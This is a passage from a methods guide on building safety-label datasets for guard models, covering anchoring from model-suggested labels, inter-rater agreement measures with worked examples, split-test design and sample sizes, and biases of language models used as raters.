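The suggestions also made the model look better. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, though its output was the same in both cases. A team that lets a guard model suggest the labels for its own test set can expect similarly inflated scores. High agreement between the raters won't reveal the problem, because they have all seen the same suggestions.

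Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels, so they couldn't rule out that some suggestions corrected real mistakes. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that students who saw suggestions labeled more accurately and agreed with each other more. Good suggestions can help, but a team can't tell from the reviewed labels alone whether its own suggestions are good.

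Some errors are much easier to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted the errors. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts. A wrong safety label is usually of this last kind, because the rater has to apply the policy to see that it's wrong.

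Since everyone in this experiment saw suggestions, the 31% may reflect how hard the rules were rather than how much the suggestions influenced people. Skeptics of AI were more willing to overrule suggestions. They caught more errors than people with a favorable view of AI, but also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. Neither did making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong, so a few planted errors at the start may not be enough to make raters careful.

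Extra work mainly made people more willing to accept the figures they saw. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer than the other half did. They let more wrong figures through but changed fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared in the fuller analysis.

Safety schemes often build in the same imbalance. If "unsafe" leads to a question about the type of harm and "safe" leads to the next item, "safe" is less work. Similarly, if a scheme asks for a reason only when raters are unsure, saying they are sure is less work. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, which means paying a second person to read those items. A team could also attach a follow-up of similar length to every answer, such as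 asking confident raters which rule they applied, but this slows down the easy items.

The most direct protection against anchoring is a blind first rating, in which raters choose a label before they see the suggestion. The team keeps that label even if the raters later revise it. Showing the suggestion below the text is a weaker measure. In an experiment on numerical estimates in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people who saw an anchor before the background information moved about 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value. People who saw it afterwards moved about 68% of the way, so the anchor still affected their estimates.

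Blind rating gives up whatever time the suggestions would have saved, which may not be much. Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers took an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions, 66 with highlighted ones and 78 with GPT-4's suggestions as text, although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Hiding the suggestions for only a random tenth of the training items and for the whole test set would give up less of any time saved. With 5,000 training items, that gives 500 blind ratings, enough to estimate the share of unsafe items to within about four percentage points. This is precise enough to detect a shift as large as the one in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, but not a shift of one or two points.

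## Testing a scheme and measuring agreement

Before paying for thousands of labels, a team needs to know whether its scheme works. The usual test is to have two or more people label the same items and then measure how often they agree. But agreement depends not only on how well raters understand the task but also on the number of options, the mix of items and what the team does with borderline labels. A team has to run an experiment to find out whether one scheme is better than another.

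### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. It is easy to understand, but it counts agreements that happen by chance. If two raters each label 90% of items safe at random, they will still agree on about 82% of all items.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement* (2022) gives the formula:

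κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value.

Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between "safe" and "borderline" as heavily as one between "safe" and "unsafe". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. On a three-level scale, labels one level apart get half credit with linear weights and three-quarters with quadratic weights.

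Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement you would expect from shuffling all the labels. Alpha works for any number of raters. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) points out that it also works when ratings are missing. This makes it convenient for crowdsourced projects, where different people label different items. Alpha can also weight large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

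### A worked example

Suppose two raters label the same 100 prompts.

| | B: safe | B: borderline | B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe | 50 | 8 | 2 | 60 |
| A: borderline | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| A: unsafe | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 50 + 6 + 12 = 68 prompts. Chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.43. Krippendorff's alpha, if it ignores the order of the labels, is also 0.43.

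With linear weights, each of the 28 one-level disagreements counts as half an agreement. Observed agreement rises to 0.82 and chance agreement to 0.60, which gives a kappa of 0.55. The team could also convert the labels to safe and unsafe before calculating kappa, or drop every prompt that either rater called borderline.

| Treatment of the labels | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
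| Three categories | 68% | 44% | 0.43 |
| Three categories, linear weights | 82% | 60% | 0.55 |
| Three categories, quadratic weights | 89% | 68% | 0.66 |
| Permissive mapping (borderline counts as safe) | 84% | 68% | 0.50 |
| Strict mapping (borderline counts as unsafe) | 80% | 52% | 0.58 |
| Borderline prompts dropped | 94% | 67% | 0.82 |

On a widely used scale from 1977, these results range from "moderate" to "almost perfect" agreement, though the raters' judgments are the same in every row. The 0.82 is the most misleading figure because it excludes the 34 prompts the raters found hardest.

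Published studies differ in how they handle "uncertain" labels and whether they weight disagreements. *CyberDualEval* (2026), which had three people label dual-use cybersecurity content, treated "uncertain" labels as missing. This probably made little difference, since only 24 of the 1,290 annotations were "uncertain". The choice of weights mattered more, as average kappa was 0.52 with linear weights and 0.65 with quadratic ones. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) kept "uncertain" as a category and used no weights. On one question, its two annotators agreed 52.5% of the time, the same as the exact agreement rate in *CyberDualEval*, but their kappa was only 0.12.

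An agreement coefficient can't rank label schemes by itself. Removing a label usually raises percent agreement because it leaves fewer ways to disagree. Two people choosing at random among three equally common labels agree a third of the time, and with two labels they agree half the time. *Beyond Keywords* (2025) compared two schemes for having language models detect ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. One scheme had an extra label for uncertain or irrelevant sentences. Without that label, some of the models gave more consistent answers from run to run, and the paper concludes that simpler schemes help both people and models. But two of the models also labeled more sentences "not ableist" under the simpler scheme, and greater consistency doesn't show that the new labels were better.

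Merging labels afterwards also doesn't show what raters would do under forced choice. Suppose the two raters in the example keep all their "safe" and "unsafe" labels and replace only the borderline ones. If every replacement matches the other rater's label, they will disagree on four prompts, and kappa will be about 0.9. If no replacement matches, they will disagree on 38 prompts, and kappa will be about 0.1. Strict and permissive mapping each change every borderline label to the same label, which real raters are unlikely to do. Real raters might also change some of their other labels once the middle option is gone.

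Looking at the borderline category directly is more useful. Rater A called 20 prompts borderline, and rater B agreed on six of them, or 30%. B called 20% of all prompts borderline, so A's use of the label only weakly predicts B's. This is a clear sign that the definition needs work, and it can't be seen in any of the six kappas.

### How class balance changes kappa

Suppose a rater correctly labels 90% of unsafe prompts and 90% of safe ones. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) gives a formula for kappa between such a rater and the correct labels:

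κ = 2π(1 − π)J / [π(1 − γ) + (1 − π)γ]

π is the true share of unsafe prompts and γ is the share that the rater calls unsafe. J is the rater's accuracy on unsafe prompts plus the accuracy on safe ones, minus 1, which here is 0.8. The table also includes Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that assumes less agreement by chance when one class dominates.

| Truly unsafe | Agreement with correct labels | Kappa | AC1 | Share of the rater's "unsafe" labels that are right |
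|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.59 | 0.87 | 50% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.24 | 0.89 | 16% |

The rater is equally skilled in every row, but kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.24 as unsafe prompts become rarer. In real datasets, kappa can even be negative when raters usually agree. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for a question on which raters agreed exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

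*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes a dispute among statisticians about whether this is a fault. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as if raters had made every one at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike.

For safety labels, Kraemer's side has the stronger argument. When only 2% of prompts are unsafe, 84% of this rater's "unsafe" labels are wrong, and a guard model trained on them would learn to block a lot of harmless text. The low kappa reflects that problem, while AC1 rises to 0.89. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, kappa fell to zero on some tasks because one annotator gave every item the same label. Such labeling doesn't show any ability to tell the two categories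 apart, but the paper calls the zero kappa a paradox and points to the high AC1.

Still, a kappa from a dataset with 2% unsafe prompts isn't comparable with one from a dataset with 50%. Using the same prompts for both schemes only partly solves this, because the schemes may change how often raters choose each label. A team should publish the full table of labels, like the one in the worked example, so readers can calculate whichever measure they need. It also helps to test on a sample with plenty of unsafe and borderline prompts, because a random sample of 500 prompts from ordinary traffic might contain only ten unsafe ones.

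### Agreement without accuracy

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance when two raters both use "borderline" often, but not for agreement that occurs because both use it on the same items for the same bad reason, such as the length of the prompt.

*Tracking Turbulence Through Financial News During COVID-19* (2021) shows how such a habit can make the wrong annotator look unreliable. Its annotators labeled news articles negative, neutral or positive. Two of them leaned heavily toward "neutral" and agreed well with each other. A third used all three labels about equally and looked like an outlier. The paper suggests that this annotator was more willing to call news good or bad. Removing this person would have raised agreement and increased the share of "neutral" labels, whether or not those labels were right.

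Raters can also share habits because they learned to answer in the same way. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), the highest agreement between any two raters was a kappa of 0.71, between two related language models that both used only two of the available labels. The two human raters had a kappa of 0.17.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) found that agreement dropped between two rounds of labeling and, by comparing annotators in pairs, traced the drop to one new annotator, whose AC1 with the two returning annotators was only 0.08 and 0.11. A team that saw only the overall figure might have rewritten a scheme that its experienced annotators were using well enough.

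Annotators can also disagree without any of them making a mistake. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three mental health experts rate AI responses. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses, and the rest was disagreement and error. On a question about boundaries and ethical disclaimers, alpha was −0.20, meaning the experts agreed less than they would have by chance. The paper attributes this to different schools of clinical thinking. Settling this kind of disagreement requires a policy decision rather than clearer wording.

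To check whether labels are right, a team needs labels from policy experts, who ideally work independently and then discuss their answers. Experts can share habits too, but they can at least explain which rule they applied.

### Running a split test

For a split test, the team should randomly assign raters from a single pool to the two versions and keep each rater on one version for the whole job, as in the layout experiment in *Annotation Sensitivity*. A rater who has used a borderline category may keep thinking in those terms after switching to a version without it. Both groups should label the same prompts, in random order, for the same pay and over the same days. If one version runs in May and the other in June, a shocking news story in between could explain the difference in labels.

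Random assignment makes the groups of raters similar on average, but small groups can still differ by luck. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot called this great and said it would be there when the user returned. Among American raters, 70% of Black raters and 36% of white raters called the conversation unsafe. If one version of the scheme happened to get more Black raters, it would look stricter on such conversations. A team can prevent this by randomizing separately within each demographic group, or at least check the balance afterwards.

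The team should decide what to measure before it sees any labels. The worked example produced six kappas from one table, and a team that can choose among them afterwards will be tempted to report the 0.82. Testing several outcomes also makes false positives more likely. If the schemes are equally good and the team tests five unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, at least one has a 23% chance of looking significant.

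A sensible main outcome is how often raters match the expert labels. The share of prompts labeled unsafe is also worth measuring because it affects the class balance of the training data, but it doesn't show which version is right. Prompts that the experts call borderline need to be analyzed separately, since neither label in a forced choice is correct for them. For these prompts, the team can check which label raters choose. If raters call 80% of them unsafe, the data in effect follow a mostly strict mapping that nobody decided on.

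The plan should also include rules for excluding careless raters. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Excluding such raters is reasonable when building a dataset, but it can spoil a test of a middle category, where careless answers are part of what the team wants to measure. If one version makes 10% of raters stop trying and click "borderline" every time, excluding them hides the version's main flaw. The team should report the results with and without these raters, and how many people quit each version partway through.

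### How many raters a split test needs

Suppose the current scheme labels 30% of prompts unsafe, and the team wants to detect a rise to 35% under a new one. If every rating were independent, each version would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65] / (0.35 − 0.30)² ≈ 1,370 ratings.

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Detecting a rise half as large, 2.5 points, would take about four times as many ratings.

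But ratings from the same person aren't independent, because some people are stricter than others. If each rater labels m prompts, and any two labels from the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 prompts per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so each version needs about 4,700 ratings from 95 people. These could be nine or ten ratings for each of 500 prompts, though using more prompts with fewer ratings each gives a better idea of how the schemes would perform on new prompts.

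The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and it may be much too low for safety ratings. Homan and colleagues analyzed 252 people's ratings of the 1,340 conversations in the two DICES datasets. They used a multilevel model to estimate how strict each rater is and how unsafe each conversation seems, separately from the remaining noise. The estimates imply that differences between raters account for about 28% of the variation on the model's underlying scale, differences between conversations for 32%, and noise for the rest. If about 30% of yes-or-no labels are "unsafe", this gives a correlation of roughly 0.17 between two labels from the same rater.

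| Prompts per rater | Ratings per version, correlation 0.05 | Raters | Ratings per version, correlation 0.17 | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 200 | 3,500 | 350 |
| 50 | 4,700 | 95 | 12,800 | 256 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 75 | 47,900 | 239 |

Having each rater label more prompts soon makes little difference. At a correlation of 0.17, going from 50 to 200 prompts per rater nearly quadruples the total number of ratings but reduces the number of raters needed per version by only 17. Even with unlimited prompts, each version would need more than 230 raters.

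The DICES raters came from deliberately varied backgrounds and judged many kinds of harm, and a "yes" to any question marked a conversation as unsafe. Trained raters applying detailed guidelines should differ less. A pilot with a few dozen raters would give a rough idea of the correlation for a particular scheme. Many companies don't have hundreds of raters, so they can detect only larger differences. With 20 raters per version, 50 prompts per rater and a correlation of 0.05, a split test has 80% power to detect a rise from 30% to about 41%.

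### Separating the scheme from the raters

The analysis also has to allow for differences between raters. The simplest way is to calculate the share of prompts that each rater called unsafe, then compare these shares between the two versions. A version with 95 raters contributes 95 data points, not 4,700. A multilevel model is a more flexible alternative and can handle raters who labeled different numbers of prompts.

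Ignoring differences between raters can make chance differences look statistically significant. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reran an earlier analysis of offensive comments rated by 262 people, who each gave about 50 ratings. When the model allowed only for differences between comments, people aged 25 to 29 gave ratings 0.30 points lower than the comparison age group, with a standard error of 0.04. When it also allowed for differences between raters, the estimate stayed at 0.30 points, but the standard error rose to 0.16 and the result was no longer significant. Every other significant effect in the analysis also lost significance. Ignoring raters when analysing a split test would be the same mistake.

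When a panel of raters is small, the results can depend on who is on it. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three Bangla speakers rate how well emojis chosen by eight language models matched the emotion of 290 sentences. On a five-point scale, the raters' averages were 2.9, 3.3 and 4.4. A conventional test across sentences showed significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When the researchers treated the raters as a sample from a larger population, none of the differences was significant. They calculate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, and that with only three, no number of sentences would be enough. Safety teams often use three raters too, although applying a safety policy is a very different task from rating emojis.

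The problem is worse in a split test, because different people use each version. A strict rater then affects only one version, whereas in the emoji study everyone rated all eight models, so a generous rater raised every model's score. If raters vary as much as those in the DICES data, chance in assigning five raters to each version would typically shift the unsafe share by about 12 percentage points.

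When different raters will test different versions of a label scheme, they can all label the same batch with the same scheme first. That batch shows how strict each rater is, so the analysis can adjust for it. This requires extra labels, and raters may carry habits from the first scheme into the second.

Matching groups of raters on age, gender and similar traits does not ensure that their ratings show the same patterns. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the raters of another dataset into halves with similar demographics, and only about half of the patterns they found in the ratings appeared in both groups.

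A more detailed model can also show whether raters use the middle category as intended. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) asked people ten questions about each online comment and modeled the answers as

log[P(option k) / P(option k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme the question is (asking about genocide is more extreme than asking about respect), and α is how reluctant the rater is to give a high answer. The threshold τ_k is the extra difficulty of moving up from option k − 1 to option k.

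A scheme with the options "safe", "borderline" and "unsafe" has two thresholds. "Borderline" is the most likely answer over some range of severity if the first threshold is lower than the second, but it is never the most likely answer if the first is higher. For instance, if the first threshold is 1 and the second is 0, a typical rater looking at a prompt halfway between them will choose "borderline" 23% of the time, and "safe" or "unsafe" 38% of the time each.

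Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found this kind of disorder when nine language models answered the same ten questions. On the question about violence, the models had an alpha of 0.76, which many teams would consider good, but the thresholds between the five options were out of order. The dataset's creators had run into similar trouble with human raters on the question about genocide and reduced its five options to two. Disordered thresholds show that a category isn't working as a middle level of severity, but they don't prove that raters misunderstand it, because a policy may define "borderline" so narrowly that few prompts belong there.

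In a split test, a rater effect is one person's reluctance, while a scheme effect is a shift across everyone who used a version of the scheme. If raters chose their own version, the model can't separate the two effects, because strict raters may prefer a scheme with more ways to object.

### Checking for overuse of the middle category

A high share of borderline labels isn't a problem if the prompts really are borderline, so the first check should be to compare the raters' labels with expert labels. If experts call 8% of a sample borderline and raters call 20%, four further checks can help explain the difference.

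| Check | Warning sign | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline rate for each rater | A few raters are far above the rest | Retraining those raters and reviewing their labels |
| Time per item | Borderline labels take much less time than the same rater's other labels | Shorter sessions, or equal follow-up work for every answer |
| Hidden repeats | Prompts labeled borderline often get a different label the second time | A clearer boundary, with examples from both sides |
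| Follow-up question | Many raters meant "I don't know" | A separate "I can't judge" option, or specialists for those prompts |

Some variation between raters is chance. If each person labels 200 randomly chosen prompts and would call 15% of such prompts borderline in the long run, almost everyone's rate will fall between 10% and 20%. A rater at 40% is using a different standard. If rates are spread from 5% to 40%, the definition of borderline is probably the problem, and retraining one or two people won't help.

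Aroyo and colleagues measured speed by counting how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time. Speed comparisons for a middle category should use prompts of similar length, since short prompts are quick to read whatever the label. If borderline labels are slow, the rater may instead be searching the policy for a rule that isn't there, which would be a reason to fix the policy.

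Hidden repeats show how much disagreement comes from raters contradicting their own earlier labels. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language models scored the same answers 50 times, and 45% of the variation in scores came from differences between repeated scores for the same question. If a rater calls 20% of all prompts borderline but repeats the label for only about 20% of those prompts, the label is no better than a guess. If the rater repeats it almost every time, the standard is stable, though it may be wrong.

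In the follow-up question, the team asks raters what they meant by a borderline label, as interviewers did in the British survey in *Middle alternatives revisited*. Raters should answer it only after they can no longer change the label. They may avoid a label if choosing it means extra work, so the team should ask about a random sample of items, including some labeled safe or unsafe. About 100 answers for borderline labels are enough to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that meant "I don't know."

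None of these results would justify removing the middle category. Raters who click "borderline" to save effort may put just as little effort into a forced choice, and their guesses would be harder to spot. To justify removing it, a team would need a split test in which raters with only two options made fewer mistakes on prompts that experts consider clearly safe or clearly unsafe. The team would still have to decide how to label the prompts that its policy treats as borderline.

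## When a language model does the rating

Having people label a million texts is slow and expensive, so developers of guard models often use language models for most of the labeling. They put the policy, the answer options and a text into a prompt, and the model returns a label. Usually several models label each text, a rule combines their labels, and people label a small sample to check the result.

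*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a guard model trained on more than 1.19 million samples, some human-annotated and some synthetic. For the unlabeled texts, the Qwen team wrote labeling instructions, had several Qwen models apply them and combined the answers by vote, with a small set of human labels as a reference. The resulting safety labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labeled validation set.

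That still allows many mistakes. If precision and recall were both 0.9 and 400,000 of the texts were unsafe, the vote would miss 40,000 unsafe texts and wrongly flag 40,000 safe ones, though the team did clean the labels further before training. An overall F1 also doesn't show where the errors are. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, people reviewed 5% of a model's labels. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.56 for "tricky/ambiguous" prompts. Some of that gap may come from a different mix of labels, but one would expect a model to label ambiguous prompts less reliably.

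It therefore makes sense to concentrate human checks on the hard cases. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, three models label each response "safe", "unsafe" or "disputed". Experts working blind check 80% of the cases where all three models differ and a random 20% of the cases where all three agree. *SafeAtlas-VL* used a cheaper method for its images. Two OpenAI models labeled each image, and the team discarded any that the models labeled differently, which probably removed many borderline cases.

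### Which survey effects carry over

A language model that receives each text in a new prompt should avoid some problems with human raters, because it doesn't get tired and the previous text can't affect the next label. But the form of a question still changes a model's answers, often in different ways from a person's.

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tried classic survey manipulations on nine models and found that they generally failed to reproduce the human effects. The models also changed their answers after edits that made no significant difference to people. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from a US census survey. The models favored answers labeled "A", and when the researchers randomized the order of the options, the answers were spread almost evenly across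 them.

Those models are now old, but order effects also appear in later work. *Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) had three sizes of Llama 3.1 sort 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution. Li then rearranged the options or asked which ones were *not* the main contribution. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed, and larger models were more stable. In the rare categories, about half of the labels that matched the experts' were unreliable. This is a concern for safety data, where "unsafe" is often the rare label. However, a negated question is also harder to answer, which may exaggerate the problem.

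The direction of these effects is hard to predict. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order of survey answers moved the average answer by about a fifth of the scale toward options later in the list, whereas the 2023 models had favored "A". People tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, but *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a study of nearly 38,000 question variants in which models leaned toward "no" in English. In the paper's own tests, some models leaned toward "yes" and others toward "no". A model that leans toward "no" would label fewer texts unsafe when asked "Is this unsafe?" than when asked "Is this safe?"

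### Scales and the middle category

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, score texts on 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, with or without negative numbers, and with or without decimals. They converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and counted how many texts moved between the bottom, middle and top thirds when one feature of the scale changed. On average, about 20% of texts moved, but the share ranged from 8% to 10% for the sentiment of film reviews and from 29% to 40% for the toxicity of online comments.

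Some of this movement is unavoidable, because a comment that is "slightly toxic" on a five-point scale has to become "not toxic" or "moderately toxic" on a three-point one. Some is probably ordinary variation between runs. But neither explains the effect of negative numbers. On scales with decimals, the models put 47% to 52% of comments in the top third when the scale was centered on zero, and only 12% to 22% when it had no negative numbers. They seem to have treated zero as "not toxic", even though the prompt told them to give the lowest score to text without toxicity. People also avoided the negative half of the scale in Schwarz's experiment on success in life, so this is one effect that models share with people.

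*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models on 521 machine-written sentences, each rated for toxicity by 15 people. When the models used a scale from −3 to 3, they rated toxicity too high by an average of 0.31 points on a seven-point range. Among the other scales, the choice of scale moved a model's average rating by only 0.07 points.

More detailed prompts reduced the error in this experiment, whereas adding a rubric made almost no difference in the one by Jo and colleagues. This is probably because the rubric mainly divided toxicity into kinds, such as insults and threats, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompts described what each point on the scale meant and gave scored examples. A team writing a prompt for a model rater should therefore define the answer options as well as the harm.

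The best scale length is as unclear for models as for people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest agreement with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found smaller errors on scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 than on two seven-point scales, but one of those two was the faulty scale from −3 to 3. The choice of scale also depends heavily on the labels used for comparison, since Jo and colleagues found that three-point whole-number scales did best when the reference labels had three categories and worst when the reference was an average of many ratings.

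Even less evidence compares numbers with words as rating labels. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked models to assess themselves using ten phrases instead of a scale from 1 to 10, and concluded that the ratings were not just noise. However, self-assessment is very different from safety labeling.

Models also differ in how they use the middle category. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which model judges avoided the ends of the scale. But in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), the scores of 12 judge models bunched near the top. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), which used models in place of people to rate videos, Qwen's ratings clustered around the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.82 against 1.43 for people. Gemini's ratings were instead lower overall, averaging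 2.66 against 3.51 for people.

Language models can also give clear cases the middle label. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small, older models on 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which were labeled "against". The models applied that label to only 28% to 44% of the tweets and labeled too many as neutral.

Sometimes the prompt encourages models to rate near the middle. Jo and colleagues told models to use the midpoint of a left–right scale if the evidence was balanced, absent or unclear, and the models placed 44% to 67% of news sentences in the middle third. A midpoint rating could therefore mean any of those three things, much as "Needs Caution" had several meanings in the Aegis data.

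### When more than one label is reasonable

A careful rater may find both "safe" and "unsafe" defensible for a borderline text. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. People who check a model against human labels normally assume that every text has one right label, but the paper shows that forcing raters to pick one can make the wrong model look best.

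In a hypothetical set of 100 prompts, 60 are clearly safe, 20 clearly unsafe and 20 borderline, like the cyanide question. Under forced choice, the human raters call all 20 borderline prompts safe. Model A also calls them safe, but it wrongly calls six of the clearly unsafe prompts safe too. Model B labels every clear prompt correctly and calls the borderline ones unsafe.

| Comparison | Model A | Model B |
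|---|---|---|
| Label matches the forced-choice human label | 94% | 80% |
| Label is one that raters find reasonable | 94% | 100% |
| Label is right under strict mapping | 74% | 100% |

Model A comes out ahead in the usual comparison, although it is the only model that makes indisputable mistakes. The human labels already counted the borderline prompts as safe, so the comparison used permissive mapping although nobody had chosen it. An operator who wants permissive mapping might still prefer model A, but should make that choice knowingly.

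Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to tick every label they find reasonable. The team then decides how many raters have to tick "unsafe" before a text counts as unsafe. Alternatively, the team can add a "maybe" label and tell raters to choose it whenever both labels are reasonable. In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, they prove that forced-choice labels without a "maybe" option can't reveal how often raters found both labels reasonable, even if the raters never make a mistake. In their simulations, one rating per item with "maybe" was as useful for selecting a model as three ratings without it.

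Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. In the worst case, the usual method selected a model that performed 31% worse than the one their method chose. In one example, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice.

In the Civil Comments data, a model's measured agreement with human raters can depend heavily on an answer nobody recorded. The published ratings combine "Not Toxic" with "Hard to Say", so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of the raters who gave these answers would also have accepted "Toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same filtering decision as the human raters on 61% of comments, and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched them on 42% of comments, and Mistral Small on all of them. Both models are old, but evaluating a newer one on these ratings would still require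 an assumption about the missing answers.

Raters still need a separate "I can't judge" option, or some will tick both labels to mean that. A team that already has forced-choice labels doesn't have to start again, since Guerdan and colleagues estimate that about 100 items rated under both schemes are enough for a reasonable correction.

### Why ten votes are not ten raters

Repeated runs of one model give different answers, and Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that the scores of model judges were almost arbitrary in the worst cases. Combining several runs removes some of this noise, but every run shares the same training and prompt, so a majority vote can also make a mistake more likely. If the policy allows the cyanide question but a model calls it unsafe in 70% of runs, the majority of nine runs will call it unsafe about 90% of the time. Turning off the randomness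 makes the label repeatable, but the label still depends on the model and the wording of the rubric, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. If the errors of n models have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

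independent votes. The denominator is the same correction that a split test needs when each person labels many prompts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026) each estimated this number for a panel of model judges.

| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
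| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 10 judges | about 0.2 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Adding judges soon stops helping, because the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.6 at a correlation of 0.39. Using models from different families helps more. In *SynthAVE*, which labels product data, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. At 0.53, even a hundred models would provide fewer than two effective votes. The models that labeled the Qwen3Guard data all came from one family, so their combined vote may be worth little more than a single model's, although nobody has measured these correlations for that panel.

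Even a unanimous panel can be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. A team that accepts unanimous labels without checking any of them would miss these shared mistakes.

High agreement among models is weak evidence that their labels are valid, because the models may share conventions that people don't. The 120 combinations of model, prompt and scale that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.96 on toxicity, while the human raters had 0.68. Panels of models are still worth using, since averaging three different models brought toxicity ratings 35% closer to the human average.

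### What to vary before trusting a model rater

A label scheme is much easier to test on a model than on people. The same model can label the same texts under every version of the scheme with no memory of the previous one, so the team doesn't need hundreds of raters to average out their differences. Testing 500 texts with two option orders, with and without a borderline category, under three definitions and on three model families takes 18,000 labels. Running the full test twice shows how many labels change even when the scheme stays the same. If 4% change on a plain rerun and 5% change when the option order is reversed, the order has little effect.

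A team can pick out borderline texts for the test using the method in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026). Each text gets two human labels, one under strict rules and one under lenient rules, and counts as borderline if the labels differ. The selection therefore doesn't depend on the models being tested.

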